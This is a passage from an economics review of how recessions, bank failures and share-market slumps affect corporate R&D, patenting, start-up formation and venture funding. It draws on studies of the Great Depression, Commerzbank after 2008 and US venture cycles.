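It is much weaker support for Barlevy's own explanation, because cash-rich firms would also cut research if it became less valuable for some other reason. *Cyclical Persistence and the Cyclicality of R&D* (Ouyang, 2011) argues that a slump firms expect to last reduces the future return on research as well as its present cost. This explanation does not depend on rivals. In data on 20 US manufacturing industries from 1958 to 1998, R&D growth rose and fell with output growth in 14 industries and moved against it in six. Ouyang found that differences in how long slumps last helped to explain this variation, and that shortages of money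 mattered too.

Shareholders' demands could have the same effect. David Audretsch and colleagues, in a paper summarised by R&D Today, argue that investors want a higher return on shares in a downturn, so managers require a higher return from research projects. This most reduces the value of projects that are slow to pay off. A payoff of 100 in ten years is worth 38.6 today if the firm requires a return of 10% a year, but only 32.2 if it requires 12%. A firm with plenty of cash may also require the higher return, so Barlevy's test cannot rule out this explanation.

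Fabrizio and Tsolmon's comparison of industries was the best attempt to isolate the effect of rivals, but its main result on R&D spending has not held up. Barlevy's theory is therefore plausible but has little direct support. Firms with money do sometimes expand research in bad times, however. Vukotic, Zubairy and Cascaldi-Garcia (2025) found that financially healthy US companies raised their R&D after innovation shocks (new technological opportunities), and raised it more in downturns. Having money therefore seems to matter most when a firm also has a new opportunity to pursue.

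The two explanations for why research spending stays steady are also hard to separate using total spending, because both predict that research falls less than other investment. But if Bloom is right, uncertain firms should start few projects and cancel few, while if Crouzet and Eberly are right, such firms should start more and abandon the ones that turn out badly. Testing this would require records of when firms start and stop individual projects, which annual R&D budgets don't contain.

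## How credit and equity shortages cut research

A shortage of finance cannot fully explain why firms cut research in recessions, because firms with plenty of money cut it too. But many firms are short of money, and research is one of the hardest things to raise it for. The best evidence that losing finance reduces research comes from cases where banks failed or stopped lending.

### Why research is hard to borrow against

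Research results are uncertain, and a lender loses money if a project fails but gains little more if it succeeds spectacularly than if it just repays the loan. Suppose a project costs 100 and has a one in five chance of producing an invention worth 1,000. It is worth 200 on average, which makes it a good investment. But a bank that lends the 100 at 10% interest gets back 110 if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails, or 22 on average. To break even, the bank would have to charge 400% interest, which would mainly attract borrowers with even riskier plans. An investor who pays the 100 for 60% of the invention's value gets 120 on average. This is why firms with risky research tend to sell shares instead of borrowing.

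Lenders usually protect themselves by taking collateral, which is property, such as machinery, that they can sell if the borrower doesn't repay. Research leaves them little to sell. Few buyers would pay much for a half-finished drug trial, for example. Most of a research budget goes on wages, and the firm gets knowledge in return, much of it in the heads of employees who can leave.

Outsiders also find research hard to judge, because the firm knows more than they do about whether an idea will work. Explaining the idea well enough to convince a lender may reveal it to rivals. A bank that has dealt with a firm for years can partly overcome this because it knows the managers and the accounts. The economist Ben Bernanke argued in 1983 that bank failures in the Great Depression did so much damage partly because they destroyed such knowledge.

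Established firms therefore pay for most of their research from profits or share sales. Banks matter more to young private firms, which cannot sell shares to the public. Chava et al. (2013) cite survey evidence that these firms rely heavily on bank loans despite the growth of venture capital (investment funds that buy shares in young private companies).

### From a failed bank to a cancelled project

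A bank failure can cut research even at a firm that never borrowed to pay for it. Suppose a firm earns 30 a year and spends 12 on research and 18 on equipment. It also has a loan of 20, which its bank renews every year, to cover wages and materials until customers pay. If the bank fails and the firm has to repay the loan without finding another lender, it has only 10 left for research and equipment and must cut the two by two-thirds overall. Research is easy to cut because stopping it doesn't reduce this year's sales.

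*Did Bank Distress Stifle Innovation During the Great Depression?* (Nanda and Nicholas, 2014) reports that many US firms in the 1930s used short-term loans that banks kept renewing, even to finance long-term investment. Some also lost access to their own deposits. Chrysler's net cash fell by $10.0 million in the year to March 1933, and the Wall Street Journal attributed $6.5 million of that directly to the banking crisis.

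A firm that loses its bank today may also struggle to replace it. *Disentangling the Effects of a Banking Crisis* (Huber, 2017) cites an estimate that only 1.7% of German firms start a relationship with a new main bank each year. When one large German bank cut its lending after 2008, its customers could not borrow enough elsewhere to make up for it, although healthy banks operated in every region.

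A fall in share prices affects research more slowly, because the firm doesn't have to repay its shareholders. It becomes a problem when the firm next needs to raise money. Suppose a company has 10 million shares and needs $50 million for research. At $50 a share, it sells 1 million new shares and the existing owners keep 91% of the company. At $10 a share, it has to sell 5 million, and they keep only 67%. The owners may prefer to drop the project, particularly if they think the price will recover. A profitable company that doesn't need new money can carry on, although its managers may require a higher return from each project.

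### French firms with and without credit

If a lack of credit stops firms from doing research in bad times, firms that can borrow should behave differently from firms that can't. Aghion, Askenazy and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Credit Constraints and the Cyclicality of R&D Investment*, using data on 13,000 French firms from 1994 to 2004. They treated a firm as short of credit if it had recently failed to pay its trade creditors, since banks are wary of lending to such firms. Their main measure was R&D as a share of the firm's total investment.

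At firms without credit problems, this share was countercyclical, as the opportunity cost argument predicts. It became procyclical as credit constraints tightened. The change appeared only in industries that depend heavily on outside money or own few physical assets to use as collateral. This supports the credit explanation, because a firm that can pledge machines and buildings should find it easier to borrow in a bad year.

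Aghion and colleagues also found that R&D at the more constrained firms dropped sharply in recessions but did not rise in proportion during upturns. These losses add up over several cycles. For example, a research budget of 100 that falls by 20% in a recession and rises by 10% in the recovery ends at 88, and a second such cycle leaves it at about 77.

The result for unconstrained firms seems to conflict with Barlevy's finding that US companies with plenty of cash cut research in recessions. Part of the difference may come from measuring R&D as a share of investment. Like R&D's ratio to output, that share can rise while R&D itself falls, in this case if spending on equipment falls by a larger percentage.

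A shortage of credit is also hard to distinguish from a shortage of good prospects. A firm that can't pay its suppliers may have products nobody wants, which would give it reason to cut research even if a bank offered it a loan. The contrast between industries makes this less likely to explain the whole result but doesn't rule it out. A better test needs firms that lost credit for reasons unrelated to their own prospects.

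### Banking crises across countries

Banking crises come closer to such a test, but banks may fail because their borrowers are already in trouble. Hardy and Sever's *Financial Crises and Innovation* reduces this problem by comparing industries in the same country and year. The comparison depends on how much outside money each industry needs. The usual measure, from the economists Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales, is:

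Dependence = (capital expenditure − cash flow from operations) / capital expenditure

An industry scores 0.3 if its typical firm invests 100 and generates 70 from its own business. If the firm generates 120 instead, the industry scores −0.2 and the firm needs no outside money. Hardy and Sever use a version of the score that counts R&D as investment.

Hardy and Sever found no sign that the 9.3% gap in patenting that ITIF reports existed before the crises, which suggests that the dependent industries were not already in decline. The result also held when they left out each country's largest industries, whose troubles could have caused the banks to fail.

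A remaining problem is that industries that need outside money may also have customers who need it. Few people buy a car without a loan, so a banking crisis could cut carmakers' sales more than food producers'. There is no similar gap after ordinary recessions, which is evidence against weak sales in general as the cause, but customers' loss of credit could still explain it.

Hardy and Sever conclude that firms dropped many projects for good. If firms had only postponed them, patenting in the dependent industries should later have grown faster than elsewhere, but it didn't. They also found that liquidity support, in which the authorities lend to banks short of cash, seemed to reduce the damage in the short term.

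A drop in patents could mean that firms did less research or just patented less of it. Peia found that R&D spending also fell more in finance-dependent industries after banking crises, but this difference did not appear after other recessions. *The real effects of banking crisis* found that intangible assets, which include knowledge and brands, shrink as a share of firms' assets during systemic banking crises.

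### Bank failures in the Great Depression

More than 5,000 US banks failed between 1929 and early 1933. The law stopped banks from opening branches across state lines, so even large companies borrowed partly from local banks. Nanda and Nicholas used this local borrowing to separate the effect of losing a bank from the effect of losing customers. For example, two listed electrical companies in different counties might sell to the same national market but depend on different banks, one of which failed.

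One study of the Great Depression matched 2,064 firms with research laboratories to more than 140,000 patents from 1920 to 1938. It measured bank distress in each county as the number of banks that suspended business between 1930 and 1933, divided by the number open in 1929. Among listed companies, an increase in distress of one standard deviation (a typical difference between counties) was associated with a 7% fall in patenting. The fall was 19% in industries that depended heavily on external finance, and there was no clear effect in other industries.

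Nanda and Nicholas checked whether bad business prospects had caused the bank failures. Loans to listed research companies made up only 2% to 3% of local banks' lending, so one such company in difficulty was unlikely to bring down its bank. Companies in counties where many banks later failed had not patented less in the 1920s. Among firms in the same county and year, the same increase in distress cut patenting by 25% more in finance-dependent industries than in others. A collapse in the local economy cannot easily explain this difference, since it would hurt both groups.

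Nanda and Nicholas also looked for a cause of bank failures unrelated to business. People who don't trust their neighbours may be quicker to withdraw their savings in a panic, so they used a 1906 census to measure how divided each county was between religious denominations. More divided counties had more bank failures in the 1930s, but their firms had patented at similar rates to firms elsewhere before the crisis. Using only the differences in bank distress that these divisions predict, they again found the largest effects in finance-dependent industries. This check is useful but not strong, because religious divisions explain only about 9% of the relevant variation in bank distress. Counties with many denominations also tended to have many immigrants, and the slump may have affected those counties differently for reasons other than bank distress.

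Another weakness is that the measure of dependence comes from US companies in the 1980s. Its correlation with a similar measure from the 1920s and 1930s is only 0.28. Nanda and Nicholas got broadly the same pattern with the older measure, though some of the differences were less clear.

Private companies' patents fell by 27% relative to those of listed companies, and citations to private companies' patents fell by 45%. Nanda and Nicholas treat these figures as descriptive because private companies relied more on local customers, and the slump may have hit those customers harder.

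Despite this, the economic historian Alexander Field called the 1930s the most technologically progressive decade of the twentieth century. The chemical company DuPont spent over $1 million on research into synthetic fibres between 1931 and 1934, and by 1937, 40% of its sales came from products that had not existed before 1929. Nanda and Nicholas explain this by noting that few research firms were badly exposed to the banking crisis. About 46% were in counties with above-average bank distress, but only 13% were both in such a county and in a finance-dependent industry. Losses also fell heavily outside these firms. *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation* (2022) found a large and lasting decline in patenting by independent inventors.

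### German firms that lost one bank

The strongest evidence on whether credit shortages cause research cuts comes from Commerzbank, a German bank that cut lending for reasons unrelated to its German borrowers. In 2006 it accounted for about 9% of bank lending to German customers outside finance. It then lost heavily on investments linked to US mortgages, the investment bank Lehman Brothers and Icelandic banks. Its equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, fell by 68% between 2007 and 2009. Banks must hold a minimum amount of equity for a given amount of risky lending, so Commerzbank lent less. Its German loans had not caused the losses, and Germany had no housing crash of its own.

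Huber measured each firm's dependence on Commerzbank as the share of its main banks that were Commerzbank branches. Before the crisis, firms that used Commerzbank were similar to firms that didn't, and employment in the two groups had moved in parallel. Both groups also reported similar demand for their products throughout. After the lending cut, a firm that relied entirely on Commerzbank had 20.5% less bank debt than a firm that didn't use it, 13% less equipment and other physical capital, and 5.3% fewer employees.

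The effect on patents was much larger. Among firms with a history of patenting, patent growth from 2005–2008 to 2009–2012 was about 55 percentage points lower at those that relied entirely on Commerzbank. Huber's growth rate divides the change by the average of the two periods, so a firm that would otherwise have produced ten patents in each period would produce 5.7 in the second, a fall of 43% rather than 55%.

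Few firms relied on Commerzbank alone. Its branches made up only 16% of the average firm's main banks, and firms with several other banks did not cut jobs. The patent estimate therefore applies to firms that lose their only bank, not to German research as a whole during the crisis.

Comparing Commerzbank's customers with their neighbours may also miss some of the damage. Firms in research-intensive industries cut jobs when similar firms in their county depended on Commerzbank, even if their own banks were healthy. Huber argues that such firms benefit from one another's knowledge and a shared pool of skilled workers, so a cut at one harms the rest.

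The UK evidence is similar. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *How bank shocks affect the innovation activity of UK firms* reports that, after allowing for the fall in demand, firms whose main banks were in distress during the crisis produced fewer and lower-quality patents.

Weak banks can hold back research even while they keep lending, if they lend to the wrong firms. A bank short of capital may renew loans to a failing company, often called a zombie firm, because refusing would force the bank to admit a loss. *Does Zombie Lending Impair Innovation* (2024) compared industries with many weak banks and zombie firms to industries with few. Between 2010 and 2016, the stock of patents grew by 19.3 percentage points less in the first group, or about 3 points a year, when average growth was 4.5% a year. Fewer innovative firms entered these industries, and existing firms innovated less. But declining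 industries probably have more zombie firms anyway, so the cause is less certain here than in the Commerzbank case.

### How long the damage lasts

In all these studies, patenting falls when firms lose their banks, but the time it takes to recover varies. Hardy and Sever found a gap in patenting that lasted ten years or more. In the Depression, patenting by listed companies in the worst-hit counties had almost caught up by the end of the 1930s, perhaps because these companies could sell shares again. Hardy and Sever's gap may have lasted longer because their industry totals also reflect small firms and firms that never started.

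Damage can also appear after the banks have recovered. Commerzbank's customers reported tight credit only in 2009 and 2010, but their patenting did not fall behind until after 2011. Huber notes that patenting takes around two years on average. Patent data from 2010 would not have shown the harm done by the lending cut.

### When share prices fall

There is less evidence about losing access to the share market, and it is harder to interpret. Brown, Fazzari and Petersen (2009), in *Financing Innovation and Growth*, studied US high-technology companies during the 1990s boom and its end. R&D at young companies rose and fell with profits and with the money raised by selling new shares, but neither had a significant effect at mature companies. The effects at young companies were large enough that changes in the supply of finance could explain most of the national R&D boom.

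Better prospects raise a company's share price and also give it a reason to do more research, so it is hard to tell how much of the extra research came from easier funding. Comparing young companies with mature ones helps, because both worked in the same industries and should have seen many of the same opportunities. But if the internet created more opportunities for new companies than for old ones, research at young companies would have risen faster even if both could raise money equally easily.

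Audretsch, Drobetz and colleagues tested their argument that higher required returns hold back research, using data on listed US companies from 1977 to 2018. The equity risk premium, the extra return that investors require for holding shares instead of safe assets, had a correlation of −0.69 with the number of patents granted and −0.75 with their total value.

These correlations are weak evidence on their own. Patents take time to be granted, so each year's grants mostly reflect research that firms did before that year's risk premium could affect it. Patenting also grew enormously over those four decades, so any premium that drifted downwards over the same period would have a strong negative correlation with it.

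Comparisons between companies are more informative. Audretsch and colleagues found that a high premium reduced patenting more in research-intensive industries, and less at companies with spare money and good access to the share market. They also used R&D tax credits, which US states introduced separately, because these made the cost of funding research differ for reasons other than the share market. The results suggest that a higher cost of funding reduces patenting, but they don't show how much of the fall in research after a particular crash comes from that cost rather than worse prospects.

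### How long cash reserves last

A company can protect its research from a fall in share prices by raising money in good years and holding some of it as cash. *Cash Holdings and R&D Smoothing* (Brown and Petersen, 2011) estimated that young US companies used their cash reserves to reduce swings in R&D by about 75% during the boom and bust in share sales from 1998 to 2002. Companies with easier access to finance kept their R&D steady without drawing on cash reserves.

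How long a cash reserve lasts depends on the gap between what a company spends and what it earns. Suppose a company spends 10 a year on research, covers 4 of that from business income and holds 18 in cash. It can keep up its research for three years. If it cuts research to 7 at the start, the gap falls from 6 to 3 and the cash lasts six years. A company that expects a long slump therefore has reason to cut early, while it still has money.

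This helps explain why research can hold up at first and then fall after a crash seems to be over. It also means a short drop in share prices may do little harm to research at companies that have recently raised money. The evidence from 1998 to 2002 covers too short a period to show much about how companies would cope if they could not sell shares for five years or more.

Cash is also less useful in a banking crisis, because a company may be unable to withdraw its deposits. General Motors had about $19 million frozen during the panics of the early 1930s. In counties where more banks failed, listed research companies ended up with both less cash and fewer loans.

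## What happened to start-ups and venture funding after 2001 and 2008

New firms usually have no profits and little cash, so they should suffer more than established companies when finance becomes scarce. But a recession makes skilled people easier to hire and gives some people who lose their jobs a reason to start a company. The effect on research depends on both how many firms start and which ones.

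### How far new firms and venture deals fell

The number of new US firms fell in both downturns, but the second fall was much worse. *The Economic Future Just Happened* (Stangler, 2009), a study for the Kauffman Foundation, used Census Bureau data and found that firm formation dipped in 2001 and 2002 and passed its earlier level within a couple of years. The number of new business locations, which includes new branches of existing firms, rose during the 2001 recession. *The Growth Potential of Startups over the Business Cycle* (Sedláček and Sterk, 2014) found that 30% fewer firms started in 2009 than in 2006.

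The recession probably caused only part of that 30% fall. The comparison begins in 2006, well before the recession, and the number of US start-ups was already in long-term decline. Falling house prices may explain some of the contrast with 2001. Many founders borrow against their homes, and homes lost about 10% of their value between 2007 and 2009, whereas the earlier crash was mainly in shares.

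Very few new firms receive venture capital. Stangler expected between 400,000 and 700,000 US firms to start in each of 2008 and 2009. *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) counted 12,285 firms that received their first venture funding between 1985 and 2004, or about 600 a year. That is roughly one new firm in a thousand, so venture funding can collapse without much effect on the number of new firms.

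This is probably what happened after 2000. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf had complete data on 11,497 of these start-ups, and 43% of them received their first funding from 1998 to 2000. That is about 1,660 a year, compared with about 380 a year over the other 17 years. The dot-com crash ended this boom in venture deals but barely slowed the founding of ordinary firms.

After 2007, venture funding and firm formation fell by similar proportions. *Great Recession Babies* (Bias and Ljungqvist, 2023) cites figures showing that venture investors cut their funding of start-ups by 27.2% between 2007 and 2009. US business R&D fell far less in the same downturn.

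Howell, Lerner and colleagues (2020) found in *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?* that early-stage deals, which are a start-up's first few rounds of funding, fell suddenly from 114 a week to 75 after the pandemic reached the United States in March 2020. Later-stage deals held up much better. Venture funding for the year as a whole was resilient because investors put large sums into older companies that they already part-owned.

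The same pattern appears in earlier recessions. Howell and colleagues found that the number of early-stage deals is about 30% lower in recessions and the money invested in them 39% lower, while the number of later-stage deals hardly changes. Investors keep funding the young companies they have already backed, so the whole fall in early-stage deals comes from companies that are new to the investor.

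### Venture-backed patents in recessions

A 30% fall in early-stage deals would matter little if investors dropped only the weakest ideas. Some investors believe recessions improve the quality of start-ups because only determined founders try to raise money. Howell and colleagues tested this by matching venture funding records to 2.68 million patents granted to US firms between 1976 and 2017 and counting citations to those patents through 2019.

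Venture-backed companies produced only 3.6% of the patents, but theirs were unusually influential, with 2.9% among the most-cited 1% of all patents filed in the same month and 22% in the top 10%. Their share fell by 5.6% in recessions, from 3.6% to about 3.4%. Overall patenting also tends to fall in recessions, so the smaller share means that venture-backed patenting falls by a larger percentage.

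In recessions, the quality of venture-backed patents fell by more than their number. A venture-backed patent was 2.5 times as likely as other patents in its field to be in the most-cited 1% in normal times, but only twice as likely in recessions.

Howell and colleagues also measured originality, which is high when a patent draws on many different fields:

Originality = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Each s is the share of the patent's citations that go to one field. A patent that cites only one field scores 0 for originality, and one that cites five fields equally scores 0.8. Venture-backed patents were 2.2 times as likely as others to be in the top 1% for originality in normal times, but 1.7 times as likely in recessions. For citing academic research, a sign that an invention is close to basic science, the ratio fell from 2 to 1.6.

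Early-stage companies account for all of these declines. In normal times, their patents were about three times as likely as other patents to be among the most-cited 1%, but in recessions they were only about twice as likely. Patents from later-stage companies did not decline in quality.

The overall result on citations is not very precise. It is statistically significant only at the 10% level in the simplest version of the analysis, but reaches the usual 5% level when Howell and colleagues compare patents filed in the same field and month. The similar results for originality and use of science make it less likely that the citation result is due to chance.

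### Whether money or ideas ran short

Early-stage companies may produce weaker patents in recessions because investors stop funding risky opportunities. Howell and colleagues favour this explanation over a shortage of good opportunities. If good opportunities had become scarcer, deals should have fallen most in industries whose customers cut back most. But biotechnology, where demand depends little on the business cycle, did not gain a larger share of deals in recessions, and consumer goods did not lose share. In the spring of 2020, the fall in share prices and the fall in early-stage deals were almost uncorrelated (0.03) across 139 industries.

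Start-ups that had raised money in the six months before a recession showed no fall in patent quality. They faced the same economy as other start-ups but had more cash, so this is good evidence that a shortage of money was part of the reason patent quality fell at the others.

In the revised version of their paper, Howell and colleagues argue that investors have two reasons to hold on to their money in a recession. Struggling companies they have already funded need more help, and it becomes harder to raise money for their own funds. Investors then move towards less innovative companies that are closer to making a profit. In a 2020 survey of more than 1,000 venture investors, about 44% gave saving cash or focusing on companies closer to profit as their main reason for making fewer investments.

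An investor with plenty of money may still avoid risky companies, because these usually need several rounds of funding and other investors may not fund the later ones. Suppose a project needs $5 million for a first test, which has a 10% chance of success. If the test succeeds, another $20 million will produce a company worth $100 million, for a gain of $80 million. The expected gain is $8 million, or $3 million after paying for the test. If there is only a 50% chance that anyone will provide the $20 million, the expected gain falls to $4 million, and the project loses $1 million on average even though the idea is just as good.

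A change in investors' choices is a less certain explanation for the fall in patent quality. Howell and colleagues found no decline in recessions when they looked only at changes within each company, which suggests that the overall decline comes from a change in which companies file patents. But most US recessions since 1976 have lasted less than a year, so a company that investors chose during a recession would have had only a few months to file a patent before the recession ended. Some of the decline may instead come from companies that investors chose in better times but that were running out of cash. The test of funding dates cannot separate these two groups, because it groups companies funded during a recession with those funded more than six months before it.

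### What investors fund when money is plentiful

If investors avoid risky ideas when money is short, they should back more of them when money is plentiful. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf tested this by following their 12,285 start-ups to the end of 2010. They classified each of the 80 quarters from 1985 to 2004 as active or quiet, based on how many start-ups received their first funding that quarter.

| | Active quarters | Quiet quarters |
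|---|---|---|
| Start-ups funded per quarter | 213 | 95 |
| Share that failed | 32% | 18% |
| Share that went public | 10% | 13% |
| Average value on going public | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents filed within three years of first funding | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent | 8.4 | 5.5 |

The last three rows cover only start-ups that went public. Start-ups from active quarters failed more often, but those that went public were worth more and produced more patents, and later patents cited theirs more often.

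Companies funded in the boom failed more often, but the successful ones were worth more, which suggests that investors were funding riskier companies. The usual explanation, that investors become careless in a boom and fund worse companies, would account for the failures but not for the greater value of the successes. By this argument, when the boom ends, investors stop funding many companies that would probably have failed, but also a few that would have been exceptional.

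Companies funded in a boom might also go public in one, when investors overpay for shares, so Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compared companies that went public in the same year and allowed for the level of share prices on the day. The gap in value shrank but did not disappear. Start-ups funded in a quarter at the 75th percentile of funding activity had a 35% chance of failure, compared with 20% for those funded in a quarter at the 25th percentile, but were worth $54 million more if they went public. The pattern remained without the start-ups funded from 1998 to 2000, although the effect on failure was less than half as large.

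These figures do not show whether booms create more value overall. Based on the table, start-ups from active quarters produced an average of $37.6 million each by going public (10% of $376 million), compared with $26 million for those from quiet quarters. But if the true difference in value between companies that went public is closer to $54 million than to $176 million, the higher share of quiet-quarter start-ups going public could cancel it out. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf suspect that only the most experienced investors make money from their riskier choices.

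Another objection is that a new technology such as the internet might both attract money and be risky, so the extra money would not have caused the extra risk. To address this, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used fundraising by buyout funds, which buy established companies, often with a lot of borrowed money, to identify changes in venture funding that were unrelated to new technology. Pension funds and university endowments tend to decide how much to put into private companies as a whole, so when they put more into buyout funds, venture funds tend to receive more as well, even if start-ups have no better ideas than before.

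The link to risk was even stronger when measured using only the changes in venture activity that earlier buyout fundraising predicts. This test would be misleading if general optimism raised money for buyout funds and also made investors more willing to gamble on start-ups two years later. The same investors also changed what they funded between active and quiet markets, so inexperienced investors arriving in booms cannot explain the whole pattern.

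### Whether firms that start in recessions stay smaller

Most new firms never look for venture capital, but Sedláček and Sterk (2017) argue that a bad start still has lasting effects on them. They grouped firms by the year they started and followed each group, using Census data that cover 98% of US private employment.

Groups of firms that started in recessions employed fewer people in their first year, and the difference lasted. In the 2014 version, which covers 1979 to 2011, a group's employment in its first year had a correlation of 0.68 with its employment five years later. Employment in the whole economy showed no such persistence after two years. Most of the difference between groups came from the average size of their firms rather than the number of firms.

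Sedláček and Sterk used a model to separate two possible causes: recessions might stunt firms that would otherwise have grown, or they might change which firms start. In their model, the second cause explains most of the difference. Fewer of the firms that start in a recession have the potential to grow large. Based on this change alone, the model predicts that firms founded in 2008 would be 13% smaller on average at age five than firms founded in 2006, a gap of about 300,000 jobs, and almost 20% smaller at age 20.

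These are predictions, because the data ended when the 2008 firms were three years old. Nobody can observe a new firm's potential directly, so the model estimates it from how firms later grow. The data also cover every kind of business, including restaurants and shops. About two-thirds of US firms aged 21 to 25 in 2007 had ten employees or fewer, so an average over all firms is a poor guide to the few that do research.

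### Evidence that recessions help some start-ups

Studies of narrower groups of firms have found better results. Bias and Ljungqvist cite Ates and Saffie, who found that lenders became more selective during Chile's 1998 financial crisis and that fewer but better firms started. They also cite Hacamo and Kleiner, who found that people who graduate when unemployment is high start firms that are more likely to survive, innovate and attract venture funding. In both cases, the recession seems to have improved the mix of new firms, the reverse of what Sedláček and Sterk found for the whole economy.

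In their own study, Bias and Ljungqvist examined how a recession affects a given start-up. They could not simply compare firms that started in good and bad times, because different people start firms in each. Instead, they used the fact that the US patent office assigns applications to examiners more or less at random, and that some examiners take much longer than others. Suppose two similar start-ups apply for their first patent on the same day in 2005. One has a fast examiner and receives the patent in 2006, while the other has a slow examiner and receives it in 2008, during the recession. Many start-ups wait for a patent before they begin operating in earnest, so whether a start-up begins in the recession depends partly on which examiner it happens to get.

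The sample was 6,946 start-ups that applied for their first successful patent between 2002 and 2009. Those that received the patent during the recession were 12.1% more likely to survive for seven years. Their employment also grew by 35 percentage points more over that time, but only because more of them survived. They did not go on to file more patents, but the ones they filed were more novel, ranking 16.5 percentiles higher on a measure of how much a patent's text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones.

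The likely reason is that they kept their inventors. Normally, 43% of start-ups lost at least one founding inventor within three years of the patent. For those that received the patent in the recession, the figure was up to 25 percentage points lower, probably because larger companies had stopped hiring. By contrast, Bai (2025) found in *Venture Capital Cycles and the Startup Labor Market* that when local venture funding rose, start-ups hired more people, but the jobs did not last as long, and technical staff who joined in a boom were promoted more slowly over the next two to five years.

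Bias and Ljungqvist found no sign that start-ups in the recession group had more trouble raising money. This need not contradict Howell and colleagues, because the two studies measure different things. Howell and colleagues compared the patents of whatever companies investors chose to fund, so their result includes any change in which companies got funded. Bias and Ljungqvist compared start-ups that differed only by luck and already had an invention good enough to patent, so their sample leaves out any company that never applied for a patent because nobody would fund it. A recession could therefore reduce the number of inventive start-ups that get going while improving the prospects of those that do.

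The benefit also calls for caution because it was observed in a single recession, and because the timing of the patent affected when only about a quarter of the start-ups began. More than half would have started in better times whenever the patent arrived, and a fifth would have started in the recession anyway.

### Whether great companies start in recessions

The popular claim that about half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, began in a recession or bear market (a fall in share prices of 20% or more) comes from Stangler's 2009 study. *Recessions and Entrepreneurship*, in the Richmond Fed's magazine Econ Focus, repeated the claim and asked whether there was something special about economic hardship. Stangler used it again at the start of the pandemic, in *Why Experience, Not Funding, Matters More In New Bill To Help Startups* (2020), and reported that later updates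 had given consistent results.

Stangler found founding dates for 488 companies on the 2009 list, and 256 of them began in a recession or bear market. Official recession dates go back only to the 1850s, so he excluded 40 older companies, which raised the share to 57%. Counting only recessions, 203 of the remaining 448 companies, or 45%, began in one.

The 57% is meaningful only in comparison with how often the economy was in a recession or bear market. Stangler calculated that the United States was in recession for 31% of the months from 1855 to 2002, and in a recession or bear market for 43% of the time since 1945. Many of the companies are old, which raises the baseline, because the economy was in recession 45% of the time before 1919. Even so, the Fortune 500 seems to include more companies founded in bad times than chance would produce.

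Most of that excess arises because companies were counted by year and recessions by month. Stangler usually knew only the year a company was founded, and counted every company founded in 2001 as a recession company, although the recession covered only part of that year. The benchmark should be the share of years that included a recession. By the NBER's dates, about half of the years from 1855 to 2002 included at least one month of recession, slightly more than the 45% of companies founded in recessions. Adding years with bear markets would raise the benchmark further, so the 57% figure is roughly what chance would produce.

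The same problem affects Stangler's second list, the 500 fast-growing companies that Inc. magazine ranked in 2008. He found that 48% began in a recession or bear market. But the typical company on that list was founded in 2001 or 2002, and a bear market lasted from early 2000 until late 2002, so 48% is not obviously high.

A list of successful companies also cannot show whether starting in a recession improves a company's chances, because it leaves out those that started at the same time and failed. Stangler acknowledged this and also looked at survival. Just under half of new firms lasted five years, and that share barely varied by founding year. For the years since 1977, he found no correlation between the number of new business locations in a year and the number of Fortune 500 companies founded that year.

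Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf consider the Fortune 500 claim consistent with their own results, because start-ups funded in quiet markets fail less often and go public more often. But they disagree that quiet markets are therefore good for innovation, because the solid companies that investors back at such times are less likely to bring radical new technologies to market.

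## Whether downturns redirect invention

Investors tend to back safer start-ups in quiet markets, but established companies do most of the research and may react differently to a slump. If downturns push them into unfamiliar fields, a smaller research budget could still produce more of the inventions that matter for growth. Spending totals would not show such a shift, so economists have looked for it in patents.

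### Patent applications after 2001 and 2008

US patent applications kept rising after the dot-com crash. They grew by 10% in 2001, according to *U.S. Patent Activity* (2008), an annual table from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Growth slowed to 2.4% in both 2002 and 2003, then rose to 4.2% in 2004 and 9.5% in 2005.

US patent applications grew by an average of 6.0% a year in the 1990s. They were 4.6% below that trend in 2004 but had caught up by 2006. The total for 2001 to 2007 was within 1% of the trend, so the slowdown looks more like a delay than a loss. Applications are a rough guide to US research, because foreign residents received 46% of the US patents granted in 2001.

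The financial crisis caused a small, short fall in US patent applications. They fell by 2.1% in the fiscal year to September 2009, after growing by 6.1% the year before, according to USPTO's *Statement of Budgetary Resources*. They then rose by 4.7% in 2010, to above their 2008 level. On a slightly narrower count, the 2009 fall was the first since 1996, according to IP Today's *Corporate Patent Scorecard* (2010). The 1996 fall came in the middle of an expansion, so applications can drop for reasons unrelated to the economy. Patent grants, which lag behind applications, still rose by 6.1% in calendar 2009.

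Companies cut international applications more. Firms that want protection in several countries can file a single application under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) administers. These applications had grown by an average of 9.3% a year before 2008, when growth slowed to 2.4%, according to WIPO's *Global Economic Slowdown Impacts 2008 International Patent Filings* (2009). In 2009 they fell by 4.5%, their first fall since the system opened in 1978. Applications from the United States fell by 10.8% and those from Germany by 11.3%, but applications from Japan rose by 3.6% and those from China by 29.1%, according to WIPO's *PCT Yearly Review 2009* (2010).

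WIPO doubts that less research caused the 2009 fall in patent applications, because most research projects take several years. The fall more likely came from companies cutting their spending on obtaining patents. Some may have postponed applications, and others may have dropped them.

Companies that cut spending on patents are probably selective about which inventions they leave out. In Japan, domestic applications fell by 10.5% while international ones rose. WIPO suggests that companies in such countries kept paying to protect their most promising inventions. The United States and Germany don't fit this pattern, since their international applications fell more than their domestic ones. Still, the possibility that companies are selective complicates any study of what they invent in a slump. If a company stops patenting minor improvements, its remaining patents will look more adventurous,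 even if its laboratories are doing the same work as before.

### The case that companies explore more

The strongest evidence for redirection comes from *Heterogeneous Innovation and the Antifragile Economy* (Manso, Balsmeier and Fleming, 2019). They distinguish exploration, in which a firm searches in areas new to it, from exploitation, in which it improves what it already does. They apply a version of the opportunity cost argument to the kind of research a firm does rather than the amount.

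Suppose a successful product earns a firm $100 million in a boom and $60 million in a slump, and a failed one earns nothing. A familiar type of product succeeds 50% of the time and a new type 40% of the time, but if the first attempt at the new type works, the firm learns that the next one has a 70% chance. Trying the new type lowers the chance of success today by 10 percentage points but raises the chance next time by 8 points on average, because there is a 40% chance of a 20-point improvement.

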